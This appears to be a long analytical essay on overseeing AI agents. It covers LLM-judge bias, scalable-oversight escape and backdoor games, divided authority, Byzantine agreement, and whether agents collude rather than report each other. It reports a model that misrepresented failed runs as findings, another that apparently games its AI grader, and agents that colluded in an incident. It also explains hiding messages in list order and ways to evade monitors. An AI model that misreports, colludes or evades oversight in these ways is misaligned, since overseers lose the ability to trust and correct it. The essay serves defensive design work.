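If models favour work they recognise as their own, hiding the author's name might not prevent the bias, because they could still recognise their style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style as a clue by having models select ready-made sentences. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients, such as a character or an event, from a list of 200, and did this 30 times. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

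Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher scores on average. Some had made better selections, which the other models also scored highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for this and for how strict each grader was, and left out two graders that gave nearly everything the same marks. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, or practically zero.

A bias returned when the selections were labeled with an author. Graders gave the same selections an average of about 4.9 points when told they were "your own selection" and about 4.5 when told they came from "another language model". All ten models gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own. The true author made almost no difference.

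By contrast, when Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. This may be because they gave the models' names, and a model may not reliably know its own name. Chae and colleagues instead told each grader which work was its own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) supports this explanation. When researchers told models that they were a different model, the models' preferences followed the assigned identity instead of the true one.

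A company can easily remove this label effect by sending work to the reviewer in a fresh conversation that doesn't indicate who wrote it. The label is strongest when an agent reviews its own work at the end of the session that produced it. Hiding the author doesn't reduce the effect of shared opinions. To address those, Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of models from different families. If one of three panel members ranks its own answer 1.22 places too high, the panel's average moves by only 0.41 places, and excluding the author's model from the panel prevents that shift too.

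### Relatives, familiar wording and long answers

A panel that excludes the model that wrote the work may still include related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied models that grade text about images and found signs of favouritism in nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen models. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that graders give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

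Familiar wording may explain some of this. Wataoka and colleagues, as summarised by Ansari and colleagues, found that graders give higher scores than people do to text the grader can easily predict (low-perplexity text). A model's own text is usually easy for it to predict, and text from a closely related model probably is too. A grader could therefore favour both kinds of text without recognising their source.

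Graders also favor long answers. Ansari and colleagues describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers still received high scores after being paired with unrelated questions. A doctor would reject such an answer at once. Ansari and colleagues also warn that a medical answer can sound confident and correct while leaving out something important, an omission that a grader can detect only if it has information about what the answer should include.

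In the medical study, self-preference persisted with or without detailed marking criteria. Pombal and colleagues, whom Ansari and colleagues also cite, found that it persisted even when graders answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each response.

A worker can learn to exploit whatever its grader rates highly. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained did so by writing longer and longer criticisms. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suspects something similar in a current model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the model as very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when that differs from what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but training against an imperfect grader would tend to produce this behavior.

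### Mistakes that a write-up can hide

The research group Epoch AI has tested current models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. It grades the results against the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met this standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

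In an earlier round of the same tests, the model doing the work overlooked its own mistake. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about what the tested models could do.

A reviewer who read only the write-up would see a surprising numerical result. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have to open the failed runs and notice that they had all stopped at the token limit. In a separate test of whether models can invent new training methods, recent models achieved at most 15% of the gain from a human method. Owen and Bye (2026) answer the title question of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Reviewers of AI research therefore need the code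 and raw results as well as the worker's account.

### Why checking can be easier than doing

A modest agent can review a stronger one's work if checking the work is easier than doing it, which is often the case. Drawing up a timetable for a large school can take weeks, but a simple program can quickly check that no teacher has to be in two rooms at once. Finding a mathematical proof may take exceptional ability, while a proof checker such as Lean only has to confirm that each step follows the rules. In such cases, it hardly matters how much more capable the stronger agent is.

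The advantage disappears when the reviewer has to show that something is absent. Suppose a worker hides a fault that makes a program give a wrong result for one input. The worker needs to know only that input, while a reviewer who relies on testing may have to try every possible input. A program that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 580 years. The reviewer has to read and understand the code instead, which requires some of the skill that went into writing it.

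Work is also harder to check when nobody can say in advance what a correct result looks like. A reviewer can check a timetable against a set of rules, but no rule identifies the most promising research question or the main finding in a set of results. A reviewer who could reliably identify these could probably do much of the work as well.

In Roytburg and colleagues' data, a reviewer struggles to judge answers to questions that it could not answer itself. On general knowledge questions that Llama 3.3 70B had answered incorrectly, it gave other models' wrong answers a probability of about 42% when the alternative was correct. Random guessing would give 50%, so seeing the correct answer helped only a little, even though these questions have definite answers and the wrong ones were not designed to deceive.

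### Weak reviewers against strong deceivers

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures what happens when the stronger system is trying to get past its reviewer. "Scalable oversight" usually means methods that let people or weaker models supervise stronger ones. In the study, models played games in which one model, the Houdini, tried to escape oversight and another, the Guard, tried to stop it. Every model played both roles against the others and received a separate score for each.

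The scores use the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's score is G and the Houdini's is H, then:

probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Two sides with equal scores each win half the time. A Guard 400 points behind wins one game in 11. Engels and colleagues then compared these scores with each model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers.

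They expected ability to matter only within a certain range, and tested this on a simple game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who starts by saying "1" can reach 6, 11, 16 and 21 whatever the opponent does. Very weak models did not play well enough for small differences in ability to matter. Above that level, results improved with ability until models found the winning strategy, after which greater ability did not help.

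The four main games represent different kinds of oversight.

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy through discussion and votes.
- In Debate, a judge who cannot see the source text decides between two debaters.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a program so that it still passes its normal tests but fails on an input of the Houdini's choice, and the Guard inspects the code.
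- In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to contain it, and a third model narrates what happens.

| Game | As the Houdini becomes more capable | As the Guard becomes more capable | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | It does better | It improves faster than the Houdini | 13.5% |
| Debate | Little change | It does better | 51.7% |
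| Backdoor Code | It does much better | It improves only slightly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Little change | It does better | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks the best, but a judge could score 50% by tossing a coin, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. In Wargames, the Guard gained more from ability than the Houdini did, but that wasn't enough to give the Guard a high success rate. The Houdini's results barely depended on ability, so it must have had a large advantage from the start.

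Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to ordinary review of an agent's work. In the games played, even the strongest Houdinis won barely more than half the time against the weakest Guards. The estimate of 10.0% is so much lower because it extends the fitted trend, which may not continue, to stronger Houdinis. More capable models won more often mainly because more of their altered programs worked as intended, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

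These percentages are all estimates from fitted lines, based on models that are now more than a year and a half old. The Houdinis acted deceptively because researchers told them to, and describing an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. Engels and colleagues also note that many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, which suggests real ones could be harder to find. The figures are more useful for comparing kinds of oversight than for predicting how often a real reviewer would fail.

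### What a chain of reviewers can add

When a system is much more capable than the trusted reviewer, a company could try checking it in steps, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. Suppose the reviewer has a general rating of 1,000 and the system that needs checking has 1,400. The reviewer first checks a system rated 1,200. If that check succeeds, the company trusts the intermediate system and uses it to check the one rated 1,400. Each gap is only 200 points, but both checks have to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of their probabilities.

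Whether this helps depends on how the two roles compare when both players are equally capable. The table applies the formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming each point of general ability adds one point to a model's score in either role.

| Guard's lead when both are equally capable | Direct check | One intermediate system | Three intermediate systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 2% |
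| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

In the second row, the Guard's lead equals the gap, so a direct check succeeds half the time. With one intermediate system, the Guard is 200 points ahead in each check and wins 76% of the time, so both checks succeed about 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76). With three, each check is easier, but all four must succeed. In the first row, where neither role has an advantage, any chain is worse than a direct check. A chain can therefore improve oversight when the task already favours the reviewer, but it can't make up for a task in which deceiving is easier than detecting.

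The estimates for the four games already assume the best number of steps, so a longer chain would not raise them. Extra reviewers of the same work may catch more faults, but each system added to a chain creates another chance to trust something that should have failed its check.

A chain also doesn't let a company rely only on modest agents, because the later reviewers must be nearly as capable as the system at the end. The company therefore has to build and trust several powerful systems on the way. The calculation treats the checks as independent, but a deceptive system that passes its own check could deliberately approve the next system, and every later check would then be worthless.

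The risk also accumulates if the company repeats the whole process for each new model. Engels and colleagues show how to calculate when the cumulative chance of permanent failure would reach one half. If each round had a 1% chance of such a failure, that would take 69 rounds, or less than six years for a company that replaced its models every month.

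## How can authority be divided so that no single agent can cause harm?

Finding a fault prevents harm only if someone can act on it. In the password-reset example, the releasing agent could ignore the reviewer's warning because it alone controls the live site. A company can avoid this by setting permissions so that no agent can complete a harmful action by itself. It can also give more than one agent the power to stop such an action.

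### Splitting one action between agents

Human organisations have long separated duties so that, for example, the person who requests a large payment cannot also approve it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends extending this practice to AI agents.

*ContextNest* (2026) divides authority over the documents that agents rely on for information. In the system's governed mode, nobody can publish a version they wrote themselves, however senior they are. The server that changes a document's status enforces this rule, so users cannot bypass it by altering the program on their own computers.

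*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, can assign one agent to build a program and another to run it. The first cannot run the program, the second cannot change it, and neither has a network connection while doing its task. Approvals specify the exact contents of a file, so an agent cannot get a harmless version approved and then substitute another. Agents can give permissions to agents they create, but never to themselves.

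An agent can still get around a division of authority by asking another agent to act for it. Security engineers call the agent that complies a "confused deputy". Language models are prone to this mistake because they tend to treat a request from another agent as legitimate. Reid and colleagues recommend checking an agent's authority at every sensitive action, not just at the start of a task, and narrowing permissions each time one agent delegates to another.

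An agent can also get around divided authority by supplying false information. If the program that controls releases relies on the agent that wrote the code to report whether the tests passed, a false report is enough to release the code. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) therefore requires components other than the agent under review to confirm the decisive facts. In its design, an attacker would have to take over two people's accounts to change the rules. All these schemes depend on the separate parts not colluding to get around the rules, a condition the paper also states.

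### How many approvals to require

Under k-of-n approval, an action goes ahead once k of n reviewers approve it. A higher k blocks more harmful actions, but also more good ones. The table uses the five reviewers from the earlier example, each of whom approves 20% of harmful actions and rejects 5% of good ones. Mistakes are independent in every column except the last, where half of each reviewer's mistaken approvals come from a shared blind spot.

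| Approvals needed | Good actions blocked | Harmful actions approved | Harmful actions approved with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | practically none | 67% | 50% |
| 2 of 5 | practically none | 26% | 19% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.7% | 10.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 23% | 0.03% | 10.0% |

Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and reviewers make independent mistakes. Raising the requirement from three approvals to four stops about five more harmful actions and blocks about 210 more good ones. Raising it from four to five stops, on average, less than one more harmful action and blocks about 2,000 more good ones. With the shared blind spot, raising the requirement from three to five stops only about one more harmful action.

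If an action needs approval from k of n reviewers, any k dishonest reviewers can approve whatever they like, and any n − k + 1 can block any action. Under a four-of-five rule, it takes four colluding reviewers to approve a harmful action, but only two to stop all work. Work also stops if two reviewers are offline.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes choosing reviewers partly by how rarely they have failed on the same past cases. It treats reviewers that share a model, prompt template or reference documents as likely to fail together unless tests show otherwise.

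### Reaching agreement when some members lie

Counting approvals is easy when one trusted program receives them all. Agents with different owners may have no such program and have to rely on messages from one another. A dishonest agent can then tell one agent that it approves and another that it objects.

Computer scientists call a member of a group "Byzantine" if it may behave in any way at all, including sending contradictory messages. The name comes from a story about generals who surround a city and must agree whether to attack, although some of them may be traitors. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) showed that a group exchanging unsigned messages needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them are Byzantine. Agreement means that all honest members follow the same order, and that if the member giving the order is honest, they follow the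 order it gave.

With one dishonest member (f = 1), three members are too few. Suppose a website runs on two servers, managed by agents A and B. A coordinator tells both agents either to install a new version or to wait, and the site will break if only one of them installs it. A is told to install, but B reports that it was told to wait. Either B is lying or the coordinator sent different orders, and A can't tell which. A has to install, because the coordinator may be honest. By the same reasoning, an honest B that was told to wait has to wait, whatever A reports. A dishonest coordinator can therefore break the site by sending different orders.

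Adding a third server, managed by agent C, solves the problem. Each server agent tells the other two which order it received, then follows the majority of the three orders it has. An agent treats a missing order as "wait". If the coordinator is honest and C lies, A and B each have two true reports and one false one. If the coordinator lies, then A, B and C are all honest, so they all see the same three orders and make the same choice.

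A group needs seven members to tolerate two dishonest ones, and ten to tolerate three. Unforgeable signatures remove this limit. In the case with two servers, A and B could show each other their signed orders, see that the coordinator had signed both "install" and "wait", and agree to wait.

A trusted program that counts votes also reduces the number needed to 2f + 1, because f + 1 matching honest votes will outnumber f dishonest ones. Within one company, this is usually the simpler solution. *The Six Sigma Agent* reaches the same total by assuming that models make mistakes but don't try to deceive.

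### What the guarantee leaves out

The method guarantees that honest agents will agree, but not that their decision will be good. If an honest coordinator orders the agents to install flawed code, every honest agent will install it. Lamport and colleagues made the same point about a faulty sensor, since their method can only ensure that every computer uses the same reading.

The guarantee also stops holding when too many agents fail together. A group of ten can tolerate three faulty agents, but if all ten run on the same model, one misleading web page might fool them all. Conventional systems reduce this risk by giving each machine different software, passwords and administrators. The nearest equivalent for agents is to use different AI models, though these still make some of the same mistakes.

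Reaching agreement takes time as well. In the original method, the last round alone can require 6 messages among four members, 120 among seven and 3,024 among ten. Later methods are much more efficient. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, built a file system only 3% slower than a standard one in normal operation. Language models respond far more slowly than ordinary programs, so repeated rounds can still take a long time. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, points out that a series of dishonest leaders can keep forcing a group to start again. In Jo's leaderless alternative, some agents write answers at the same time and others score them independently.

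### Experiments with language models

Language models can fail to agree even when none of them is dishonest. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50 that at least one honest agent had started with. The agents exchanged proposals and reasons for up to 50 rounds, and the game ended early if two thirds of them voted to stop.

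In 600 games without dishonest agents, only 41.6% ended in a valid agreement. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of four (33.3% against 46.6%). Merely warning Qwen3-14B that dishonest agents might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Both models are small, and stronger ones might do much better. But ordinary code could solve the version without dishonest agents every time, for instance by having every agent adopt the lowest number. A company would do better to have agents judge a proposal and have a conventional program pass the messages and count the votes.

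Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four dishonest agents to a group of eight honest ones, and even one made agreement much less likely. The dishonest agents mostly made the group run out of time and seldom led it to agree on an invalid number. The harm from a stalled decision depends on what happens by default. If the group can't agree to release new code, the old code keeps running, but if it can't agree to shut down a harmful process, the harm continues.

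*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of seven language-model agents still performed well when six were "malicious", which appears to beat the classical limit of two. However, the faulty agents were simply weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers chose ten questions per task that strong models usually got right and weak ones often got wrong. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether weak models will adopt a better answer when they see one. An agent trying to deceive the group would be harder to correct.

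Zheng and colleagues also gave more weight to confident agents. When agents stated their own confidence, fully connected groups were right on 90% of the mathematics questions but only 30% of the safety questions. When the researchers estimated confidence from the models' internal activity, the groups got every question right. A deceptive agent can easily overstate its confidence, so the internal measure is more promising. But it requires access to the inside of every model, which agents with different owners will seldom have.

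*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) has each agent judge the messages it receives, filter out the doubtful ones and then refine its own answer. This preserved the honest agents' performance in networks where earlier methods collapsed.

### Several agents that could each prevent the harm

Approval rules and voting apply to one decision at a time, but harm often results from a series of decisions by different agents. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, study who could have stopped such a series. They call an agent counterfactually responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point in the series, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. A process has peer k-oversight if, for every harmful outcome that can occur, at least k agents are counterfactually responsible.

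Dividing control can leave no agent counterfactually responsible for a harm, meaning that no single agent could have guaranteed its prevention. Suppose three factories stand among three lakes. Factory 1 can dump its waste in lake A or B, factory 2 in B or C, and factory 3 in C or A. They act in that order, and two loads in the same lake kill its fish. If factory 1 chooses A and factory 2 chooses C, factory 3 will kill fish whichever lake it uses. Neither of the others could have guaranteed safety, because that also depended on factory 3, so none of the three is counterfactually responsible. Giving one agent control of both factory 2 and factory 3 makes the process safer, because that agent can always keep the fish alive by using the two lakes that factory 1 left clean.

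The main example in the paper has six factories. Factories 4, 5 and 6 have the same choices as factories 1, 2 and 3, and it now takes four loads of waste to kill the fish in a lake. If one AI agent controls all six factories, it can keep every lake safe by spreading the waste evenly, but no other agent can prevent its mistakes.

Now suppose Red controls factories 1 and 4, Amber controls 2 and 5, and Green controls 3 and 6. After the first three factories have acted, there are two possibilities:

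- Each lake has one load. Only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake, so no lake can end up with more than three loads, and the fish are safe.
- One lake has two loads, another has one, and the third has none. Only the lake with two loads is still in danger, and its fish will die only if both of the remaining factories that can reach it dump there. Different agents control those two factories, and either agent can save the fish by using another lake.

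Whenever fish die, at least two agents could therefore have prevented it, which is two-oversight.

Two agents are enough to achieve the same thing. Suppose Pink controls factories 1 to 3 and Purple controls factories 4 to 6. Pink can put one load in each lake, and Purple can then add at most two to any of them. Purple can also put one load in each lake, whatever Pink has done, so either agent can guarantee the fish's survival on its own.

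### Why k agents are enough

Mohsen and Naumov prove that, in general, if k-oversight is possible under some division of the decisions, it is possible with just k agents. The proof assigns every point in the process a number, roughly how many avoidable wrong choices still separate it from certain harm. A single choice can lower this number by at most one, and until harm is certain, there is always a choice that does not lower it.

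If the number starts at k, one agent can make every decision that arises when the number is one, another every decision when it is two, and so on up to k. Harm can occur only if the number falls through all these values to zero, so every agent has a chance to refuse to let it fall before harm occurs.

For the six factories, the number starts at three, so three-oversight is also possible, and the theorem implies that three agents are enough. For example, the first agent can control factories 1 and 6, the second 2 and 4, and the third 3 and 5. A lake's fish die only if all four factories that can reach it dump there. The first agent can therefore protect lake B by sending factory 1's waste to lake A, and protect A and C by sending factory 6's waste to whichever of them factory 3 did not use. The other two agents have similar strategies, so each of the three can guarantee the fish's survival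 on its own.

A computer can find such a division, or show that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the number of points in the process. Listing those points is harder. Six choices between two lakes already lead to 64 possible outcomes, and nobody could list every choice that might arise in a large software project. The method therefore suits fixed procedures, such as approving a payment or releasing code, better than open-ended work.

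### Able to prevent harm, but not certain to

An agent that could prevent harm may fail to act because it overlooks the danger, expects another agent to deal with it, or does not want to intervene. In an incident in July 2026, about 1,200 agents cooperated even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and none reported the others to a human.

Collusion can also defeat the guarantee. Two-oversight protects against one rogue agent if another responsible agent acts, but it can fail against two, because they may be the only agents that could have prevented the harm. Protecting against k rogue agents requires (k + 1)-oversight. If all the agents run on the same weights, a single flaw might turn more of them rogue than the design allows for.

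Peer oversight also helps in choosing an approval rule. If all five reviewers must approve an action, any one of them can prevent it. This rule gives five-oversight, but it also blocks the most good actions. A majority rule may give no such oversight. Mohsen and Naumov imagine three agents voting at the same time on whether to kill a cat. If all three vote to kill it, none of them could have saved it alone, because the other two votes would still have been a majority.

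### Who can stop the agents

A company that runs all its own agents has the authority to stop any of them but may lack the means. If it shuts down an agent that has created others, those others may keep running unnoticed. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown signal pass from each agent to all the agents it created. They also suggest time limits that end forgotten agents, and caps on how many can run at once. Human reviewers need the power to pause work, withdraw an agent's access and reverse actions, since a reviewer who can only approve cannot intervene when something goes wrong.

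When several organisations are involved, each can stop only its own agents and may be unable to undo their agreements. Reid and colleagues describe a company whose purchasing agent can spend up to $20,000. During several days of negotiation, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller is not obliged to cancel, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again before committing would have prevented the deal, and a waiting period before deals became final would have let the manager cancel it.

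Organisations can agree on such rules in advance when they share a platform. On the open internet, no single operator can stop a failure that spreads across many platforms. Operators could try to coordinate a halt, but Reid and colleagues note that operators' legal protection for interrupting other people's business is unclear.

### The cost of waiting

Human approval can become a formality when agents work much faster than people. If agents propose 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day, a single reviewer has about 14 seconds for each. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people approve requests by reflex. It proposes rules that automatically block certain dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones and send only the rest to a person. The rules depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo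 it. If they settled 95% of the 2,000 actions, the reviewer would have almost five minutes for each of the remaining 100. But any harmful action that the rules wrongly classed as low-risk would go ahead without a human check.

Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's workload, and slowing or pausing the agents when their output exceeds the cap. They also recommend inserting known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. These measures lose some of the speed that makes agents attractive, and they make most sense for actions that are hard to reverse.

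Delay is more dangerous when reviewers are deciding whether to stop something. A sensible rule would let any one reviewer pause an irreversible action but require several approvals to resume it. A faulty or dishonest reviewer could then interrupt work repeatedly, so a person would need to settle disputed pauses quickly.

### Who answers for a joint decision

Complete records do not always identify a culprit. Reid and colleagues point out that harm can result from many individually reasonable actions, in which case only the group as a whole caused it. Even when one agent is clearly at fault, investigators may not be able to trace its action to a person if several people's agents use the same account. Each agent instance therefore needs its own identity, linked to a named owner. Where organisations share a system, each can sign the records of its own agents' actions.

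People can also disagree about who is responsible when the facts are clear. In the three-factory example, nobody is counterfactually responsible if factory 1 chooses A and factory 2 chooses C. Under another definition, factory 2 is responsible because its choice removed the last chance of saving all the fish. In the vote about the cat, most people would blame all three agents, since each could have voted to spare it. Mohsen and Naumov call this best-effort responsibility, and note that it makes sense only when everyone acts once and at the same time.

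None of these definitions makes an AI agent answerable as a person is. A company can shut an agent down, but it cannot sue it or count on the threat of dismissal to deter it. Reid and colleagues therefore advise assigning accountability to people before anything goes wrong, such as the system's owner or whoever has the authority to approve its actions. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) adds that providers' design decisions help determine who is legally liable after a failure, although people often give this less thought at first than performance. For the password-reset change, the company could make one manager answerable for the approval rule and for the releasing agent's access to the live site, regardless of how the reviewing agents vote.

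## When should agents be expected to collude rather than report each other?

Giving several agents the power to stop a harmful action doesn't help if they all prefer to let it happen. Suppose one agent tests a change to a password-reset system and another reviews it. Both notice that old reset links still work, but they have been trained to value releasing on time. Either could report the flaw, but that would delay the release, so both prefer to stay silent.

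Drexler argued in 2019 that designers can readily prevent this kind of collusion, even among systems far more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn that superintelligent AI could be catastrophic, disagrees. He expects sufficiently capable agents to find a way to cooperate, however people arrange them.

### Drexler's conditions

Drexler was writing about "oracles", systems that only answer questions. People might want to ask a very capable oracle how to make AI safe, but it could deceive them. Asking other oracles to check the answer helps only if they don't join in the deception. Drexler's solution is to treat every system as a possible conspirator and arrange the group so that conspiring would probably leave a system worse off. The 2019 report lists five conditions that disrupt collusion, and the 2025 restatement adds limited communication as a sixth.

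Two of the conditions, a large number of agents and a plan that fails if even one of them defects, work together. Adding agents makes a cover-up harder if a single report is enough to expose it, because every agent then has to stay silent. A designer can arrange this by giving every reviewer a direct line to a person who investigates each report. One reader objected that authoritarian rulers keep their inner circles small, because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough supporters for a coup. But a coup can succeed with only some of the members, so the comparison doesn't apply to a cover-up that any one agent can expose.

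The third condition is that agents differ in knowledge, history, role and objectives. If the reviewing agent shares the releasing agent's interest in meeting the deadline, it has a motive to keep quiet about faults. A designer can remove that motive by using a different model for the review and scoring it in training only on the faults it finds, which also rewards it for exposing others. The score should count only faults that a person or a test has confirmed, because a reviewer can otherwise learn to win with spurious objections, as happened in the experiment by Wells and colleagues.

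Limited communication prevents agents from agreeing on a plan or reassuring each other that they will keep to it. For example, a reviewer could receive the code and the specification and return a list of faults without ever exchanging messages with the agent that wrote the code. But even a list can carry a hidden message, because ten items can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, enough to encode almost 22 bits. A comment in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies* suggests removing such choices by sorting the items, or by specifying the output so tightly that only one answer is correct. Geoffrey Irving replied that eliminating every hidden bit would probably take too much computation. At one bit per sentence, a thousand sentences could still carry 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text.

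Drexler also recommended giving agents one-off decisions whose results the other agents mostly cannot observe. Agents that meet repeatedly can punish each other for reporting or return favours. A designer can prevent this by starting each review from the same stored model, with no memory of earlier reviews, and by keeping the source of a report secret.

Finally, agents should lack shared knowledge of the facts that would help them collude. A reviewer does not need to know how many other reviewers there are, which models they run on or what they gain from a release. Without those facts, it cannot easily judge whether it is safe to stay silent.

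Drexler argued that most of these arrangements are good engineering anyway, because varied proposals improve the answers, varied critics find more mistakes, and fixed models give stable results. Another reader doubted that the arrangements would be practical, because large language models learn from much of the same text, many will operate on the open internet, and one large model may do better than several small ones. Drexler answered that some of the measures would fail in these cases, but that his argument needs only some arrangements that work. This is a fair reply to the claim that collusion is inevitable. However, a company has to choose a particular arrangement, and a team of agents that work together for weeks, keep memories and message each other freely meets few of Drexler's conditions.

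### A game with twenty agents

In a simple model of how these conditions interact, twenty agents know about a violation. If they all stay silent, each gains 10. An agent that reports gains 1 for certain, and any agent that stays silent while another reports loses 10. These numbers measure whatever the agents' training has led them to pursue.

Suppose an agent believes that each of the other 19 will independently report with probability q. The chance that none of them does is (1 − q)¹⁹, so:

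value of silence = 10 × (1 − q)¹⁹ − 10 × (1 − (1 − q)¹⁹) = 20 × (1 − q)¹⁹ − 10

| Chance that each other agent reports | Chance that none of them does | Value of silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 9.6 | Silence |
| 1% | 83% | 6.5 | Silence |
| 3% | 56% | 1.2 | Silence |
| 5% | 38% | −2.5 | Report |
| 10% | 14% | −7.3 | Report |

The better choice switches from silence to reporting at about 3.1%. An agent that trusts the others is below that threshold and does best by staying silent, while one that distrusts them is above it and does best by reporting. Silence justifies the others' trust and reporting justifies their distrust, so the same twenty agents with the same rewards could settle into either pattern, depending on what they expect of each other.

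How much a larger group helps prevent collusion also depends on how likely each agent thinks the others are to report. If it expects each of them to report with probability 5%, it does better by staying silent in groups of up to 12 and by reporting in groups of 13 or more. At 0.1%, it does better by staying silent in groups of up to 598, so adding agents that are almost certain to stay silent is a very slow way to break up a conspiracy.

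Raising the reward for reporting is not much more efficient. At 0.1%, it would have to exceed 9.6, nearly the whole gain from colluding. At 5%, an agent would report without any reward, to avoid the likely loss.

One dependable auditor makes a much larger difference. Suppose that 18 of the other agents each report with probability 0.1%, but the nineteenth is an auditor that reports half the time. Silence is then worth −0.2, so all the other agents do better by reporting. This only works if they know that an auditor exists. A designer should therefore tell the agents that the group includes auditors, but not which agents they are.

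A company can also undo the benefit by acting only when at least two agents report, perhaps to avoid false alarms. A silent agent then loses 10 only if two or more of the others report. If each of the others has a 5% chance of reporting, the chance of this is about 25%, and the value of silence rises from −2.5 to 5.1. Investigating every report is expensive, but requiring corroboration can lead agents to collude when they would otherwise have reported.

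### Agents that predict one another

In a 2022 reply to Drexler, Yudkowsky imagined twenty entities, much smarter than their designers, that can all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. They do not want to produce the outcome the designers want, and they may think of strategies the designers missed. He thought it arrogant to expect them to accept a result that is bad for all of them merely because people had set up incentives for betrayal.

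He also suggested how agents could cooperate without exchanging messages. Each agent considers the ways the others might think and estimates how likely they are to cooperate. If the estimate is high enough, the agent cooperates too. In the reporting game, each agent only has to be confident that each of the others will report less than about 3% of the time. Staying silent is then in each agent's own interest, so they don't need loyalty to one another.

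A designer could respond by making reporting profitable even when everybody else stays silent. Suppose all the agents that report must share a single bounty of 12. A lone reporter receives 12, more than the 10 it would get from joint silence. If all twenty report, each receives only 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent gains by reporting whatever the others do, yet all of them would be better off if nobody reported.

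Yudkowsky thinks that sufficiently intelligent agents would cooperate even here, because each could see that the others were reasoning in the same way. The programmer George Hotz (geohot), who debated him on this question, argued in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023) that if the players meet only once, each wants to persuade the other to cooperate and then betray it, so both defect. He also expected AI systems to remain "inscrutable weight matrices" and not to become more like formal systems. In that case, agents would have to guess how others would behave instead of relying on a proof.

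In Yudkowsky's account, people cannot break up such a coalition by offering to join it, because they cannot predict the agents as well as the agents predict each other. If people could predict an AI that well, they could bargain with a single one or build one they knew would cooperate, and they would not need a group of agents that check each other.

He also saw a danger in the checking itself, because an AI that looks for deception in other AIs has to think about minds, adversaries and lies. If he had to use a powerful system, he would prefer one that worked only on a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that went off if it began to reason about minds at all. A company that trains capable auditors to recognise deception may also be teaching them to deceive.

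Drexler's argument does not rely on keeping the agents less intelligent, as he says in a reply collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*. In 2019 he had already considered a worst case in which isolated systems infer that others like themselves exist and reason their way into a joint plan. He argued that systems capable of this would also infer that the group contained systems unlike themselves, including competitors and adversarial judges, and would correctly conclude that deception was risky. In the reporting game, better prediction helps agents collude when the others are likely to stay silent, but leads them to report when an auditor is likely to expose them.

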